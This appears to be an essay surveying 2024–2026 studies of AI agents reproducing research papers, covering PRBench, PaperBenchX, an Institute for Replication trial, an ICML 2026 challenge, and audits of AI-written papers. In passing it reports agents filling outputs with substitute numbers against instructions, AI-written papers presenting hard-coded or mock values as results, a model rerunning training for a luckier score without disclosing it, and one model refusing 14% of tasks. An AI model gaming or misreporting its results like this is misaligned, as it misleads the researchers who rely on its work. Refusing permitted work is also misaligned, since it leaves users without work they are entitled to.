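Access to the code added 34 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Claude. It mattered far more than the choice of agent, since the two did about equally well in each condition.

Even with the code, the agents missed more than a quarter of the targets in papers that people had already reproduced. Strict rules account for some of these misses. Agents could fix file paths and software but not change the analysis, and they could not revise their choices once they had a complete set of numbers. The scores also depend on what counts as a match. The main rule accepts a value that rounds to the published figure. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's score with the code drops from 73.3% to 57.4%, while Claude's hardly changes. That 15.9-point drop is about half as large as the difference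 that having the code made to GPT-5.5's score.

The manuscript contained the published values in both conditions, and the team's checks can't completely rule out copying. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (April 2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues withheld the published results from their agents. They used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible. A language model turned each paper into a description of the methods and a set of blank tables. The agents received these and the data, but not the paper or its code.

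The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, gave 91% of its regression coefficients the right sign, and other agents got 78% to 85% right. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent never produced, nearly a fifth of the total for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. Counting those as failures lowers its share of correct signs to about 74%.

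Close numerical agreement was rarer. The same agent got 43% of its coefficients to within 2% of the published value, but only a little over a fifth of its tables earned the top grade, which required near-exact results on average. Such an agent would be fairly useful to an economist who wants to know whether an effect is positive, but not to a data editor who needs the table to match.

Kohler and colleagues had another model trace the discrepancies to their causes, and the largest group came from methods that the papers described incompletely or wrongly. For example, one paper didn't explain that Democrats were coded as party 200 in its data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and got closer to the published table. An agent can do well by guessing the missing detail correctly, but its guesses may change between runs. When the team ran two agents three times on 20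 of the papers, about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs of the same agent, although most table grades changed by no more than one letter.

A looser definition of success gives much higher rates. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human reanalysts. A system that always endorsed the original claim would score 100% on this measure, so the model's higher rate doesn't prove that it analysed the data better than the humans did.

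### Partial credit and complete reproduction

Two benchmarks in the natural sciences and engineering report both partial credit and complete success, and the two figures differ widely. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) asks agents to reproduce 30 physics papers whose results experts at Peking University had already reproduced. The agents received only the instructions and the paper. The scoring puts more weight on results than the invented example above does: 60% for data accuracy, 30% for the code, and 5% each for understanding the method and producing all the required files.

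Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 34%. It earned 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, but 43% for its code and 21% for the accuracy of its data. A complete reproduction required a score above 90% on all four, and no agent managed this on any paper. The same model had solved 38 of the 39 tasks in the revised CORE-Bench, where it could run the original code.

Many of the errors in PRBench produced no warning. For a paper on how strong laser fields ionise atoms, an agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in its program, which still ran but excluded the most important part of the process. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced an odd result back to its cause. In several tasks, an agent whose simulation failed filled the output files with numbers from a simplified formula or a fitted curve, against the instructions. Anyone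 who checked only that the files existed and looked sensible would have accepted them.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tests much stronger models. Its 93 tasks range from antenna design to chemistry and robotics, and agents have to use each field's own simulation software. Experts had built a working solution for every task, so none was impossible. After an agent finished, the team deleted its outputs, reran its program and graded only the new outputs.

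GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average rubric score of 59%. It fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (14%), scoring above 90% on each. None of the ten agents fully reproduced any of another 71 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the agents' work, including its own, which could have favoured some agents. If the grading was too generous, the true rate of full reproduction would be even lower.

Three of the models also appear in the Qwen team's table of code-only PaperBench scores:

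| Model | PaperBench, code only | PaperBenchX, partial credit | PaperBenchX, full reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |

The models' ranking reverses between the first column and the other two. The fields and scaffolds differ, and Fable 5's scores on PaperBenchX include attempts by another model, Opus 5, at the 14% of tasks that Fable 5 refused. Still, a model's rank when its code was graded without being run did not predict its rank when its results had to hold up in a rerun.

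Agents scored lowest on validation, which means processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. Across all agents, scores averaged about 62% for building the model and for running it, but 43% for validation. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both building and running, only 53 (17%) counted as full reproductions. On one task, which involved simulating a device for coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation. Wu and colleagues trace such failures to wrong settings, faulty models of the physics, or mistakes in extracting the result.

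## A trial with researchers, an open challenge and Sakana's AI Scientist

Most benchmarks test agents that work alone, but a journal is more likely to give an agent to a researcher. In 2024, the Institute for Replication ran a randomised trial of different ways to divide the work between researchers and ChatGPT. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, published in *PNAS* in June 2026, covers seven one-day events with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social science paper, look for coding errors, and run up to two further checks on the findings.

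### Working only through ChatGPT

The organisers randomly assigned teams to three conditions. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 or GPT-4o at the time, and were not allowed to read the paper or look at its code and data. They uploaded the files with a picture of the table or figure to reproduce, and asked ChatGPT to do the analysis in its built-in Python environment. If that failed, they could run R or Stata code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had given them. They could correct file paths and set up software themselves. The organisers trusted the teams to follow these rules.

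| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduction | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organisers had already reproduced every selected result with small changes, such as new file paths, so difficult papers don't explain the low AI-led rate. The papers' code was in Stata or R, but ChatGPT's own environment ran Python, so AI-led teams often had to copy code and error messages back and forth. In focus groups the following spring, AI-led participants complained of made-up reasoning, lost context and long rounds of debugging.

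Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call 37% a lower bound on what an autonomous system could achieve. Such a system could use better prompts and make several attempts in parallel, and a trained assistant could supervise it at lower cost than a senior researcher. But in one respect the figure overstates what AI could do alone in 2024, because people wrote the prompts, ran the code and fixed the file paths. With 13 successes in 35 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

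Later agents have almost certainly overtaken it. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of social science papers without anyone relaying its commands. The finding that AI slows people down probably no longer holds either, since evaluators in a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues took about twice as long without a coding agent as with one.

The trial is less informative about whether ChatGPT helped the AI-assisted teams, because human-only teams succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement. After adjustment for differences between teams, the AI-assisted success rate was about two percentage points lower than the human-only rate, with a 95% range from 14 points lower to 11 points higher.

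### Finding errors in the code

At each event, two of the papers contained coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public. The organisers classed an error as major if it could affect the claim being tested, as a wrongly constructed variable might. AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than human-only teams, which could mean people read code less carefully when they can ask a chatbot.

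The evidence for this is fairly weak. The unadjusted difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Human-only teams that used Stata found more major errors than any other group, so they may account for most of the gap. The share of known errors missed was only four percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, a difference that chance could easily explain.

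All three groups were poor at finding the known errors. The average team missed 85% of them, and the regression results imply that even human-only teams missed more than three-quarters. A journal that replaced a one-day human check with an agent would therefore lose a weak safeguard against coding errors, but a good one against results that don't reproduce.

Newer systems can produce useful lists of errors. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes an automated pipeline for comparing the claims of 100 randomly chosen machine learning papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This suggests that the pipeline seldom raises false alarms, but nobody knows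 how many errors it overlooked, a measure on which the teams in the 2024 trial did badly.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

The 2024 trial used 12 papers. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, tried to cover a whole conference. From 15 July to 2 August, anyone could choose a paper accepted at ICML 2026, have a coding agent try to reproduce it, and publish a logbook of the experiments. An LLM judge then marked each claim as verified, falsified, inconclusive or "toy", meaning the agent had tested it only at a reduced scale. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists $4,000 of computing credit in prizes.

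Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and accepted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

These percentages are not reproducibility rates for machine learning, because participants chose their own papers and could favour those that were cheap to run or came with good code. Results also varied greatly between participants. According to a recount by a commenter on a post by ProCreations, the leaderboard's runner-up, the judge verified 91% of the claims that the leading participant tested. Almost half of all the papers in the challenge had no verified claim. The leader may have picked easier papers, but many of the other participants'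 failures probably reflect a lack of time, money or skill. Abid attributes many inconclusive cases to missing files and small-scale tests.

Small tests were common because computing power was scarce. Hugging Face offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 participants, which buys little computing time for machine learning. In its instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, it asked for at least one substantial experiment per claim where feasible. It also let agents replace a paper's language model with a similar open one, without the result counting as toy, provided the model wasn't the point of the research. Some tests had little to do with the original research. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tested a paper about where honesty emerges during a model's training by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems, but labelled the results as toy in the logbook.

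The same judge model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook on whatever evidence the agent had collected. The commenter found 405 claims in 240 papers that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical corollary that covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested exactly 2/3 in 60 configurations and found that the corollary failed there, so the judge marked it falsified. Another participant's agent tested mostly smaller values and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and the judge marked the corollary verified. Both verdicts fit the evidence in their logbooks, but only ProCreations's agent had tested 2/3 itself.

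The points system may have encouraged premature verdicts. According to the commenter, a verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result one and an inconclusive result none, so an agent gained no points by admitting it couldn't tell. More than half of ProCreations's 267 falsifications concerned claims that another agent had recorded as verified in its logbook. Abid acknowledges that later review disproved some of the falsifications.

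The challenge was more useful for finding mistakes. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs equally long. Several authors have confirmed problems and begun correcting them. A counterexample to a theorem is easy to check once found, so even an agent that is often wrong can be worth running to look for mistakes.

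### Sakana's AI Scientist and peer review

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, as the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery". Beel and colleagues (2025) call this promise bold in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. Sakana put the cost at about $15 per paper.

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes four stages in the original system. A language model proposes ideas from a problem description and some starting code, then writes and runs the experiments, analyses the results and draws figures, and writes the paper. The 2025 version, AI Scientist-v2, works without starting code. It uses a tree search, in which the system tries several versions of an experiment and develops the promising ones.

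Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of the AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The workshop's reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. In March 2026, *Nature* published the company's paper on the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

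The workshop result shows that the system can write a paper that reviewers find good enough, which few people would have expected of a $15 paper a few years earlier. It doesn't show that the paper's results hold, because reviewers rarely run the code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the NeurIPS conference asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Because AI-written papers are cheap, a developer could also submit dozens and announce only the successes. Sakana's result of one acceptance from three submissions is more informative than a list of successes alone, but three papers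 are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Checking AI-written papers against their code

A more direct test is to compare an AI-written paper with its code. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this for 144 papers. Their system extracts each numerical result and figure as a separate claim. A coding agent then looks for contradictions between the paper and the code, and runs the experiments if reading alone isn't enough.

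Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, judged 21.2% fabricated and could not check the remaining 28.8%. The papers came from the original AI Scientist, two other automated systems called MLR-Agent and FARS, and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Could not be checked | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
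| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix. Rejected conference papers accounted for a fifth of the claims but half of the fabrications. FARS, the newest system, had almost no fabrications. The AI Scientist did better than average, probably because it worked from code templates and fixed datasets, but 13 of its 30 papers still contained at least one fabrication.

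"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code, or between a reported number and the logged or recomputed one, so an honest bug in a formula counts. But in about 40% of the fabricated claims, the code used hard-coded, simulated or mock values in place of the experiment or data that the paper described. One paper reported that its system reached a goal in 85.5% of test episodes, but the script had produced that figure by adding random noise to 0.85.

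Human experts checked 144 of the claims the agent, Claude Code, had flagged, and confirmed that 142 were fabricated. They did not look for fabrications it had missed, but there were probably many. On the same 30 papers, Codex raised more false alarms but found 270 fabrications that the experts confirmed, nearly twice as many as Claude Code.

The study has no comparison group of human-written papers, and the code for those papers often departs from the text too. In the audit by Iversen and colleagues, the typical NeurIPS paper with code had seven discrepancies, and only 8% of papers had code that the pipeline could find for every result it traced. The two teams counted different things, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI-written papers are worse.

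Of the 27 papers accepted at Agents4Science, 16 contained a fabrication, so acceptance was little guarantee of sound results. Among rejected papers it was 22 of 27, but with so few papers the difference could be chance. Accepted papers may also look better than they are, because the agent could not check more than two-thirds of their claims. The conference's AI reviewers caught only 14% of the fabrications that Chen, Zhao and colleagues found. The reviewers relied mainly on contradictions within the text, so they could miss a hard-coded result that was consistent with it.

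### From reproduction to new research

Two tests in 2026 gave agents research questions without published answers. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. It handled the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers Claude wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from a human-designed training method it had never seen. The paper also reports that the model repeated near-identical training runs to get a luckier score and did not mention them in its write-up.
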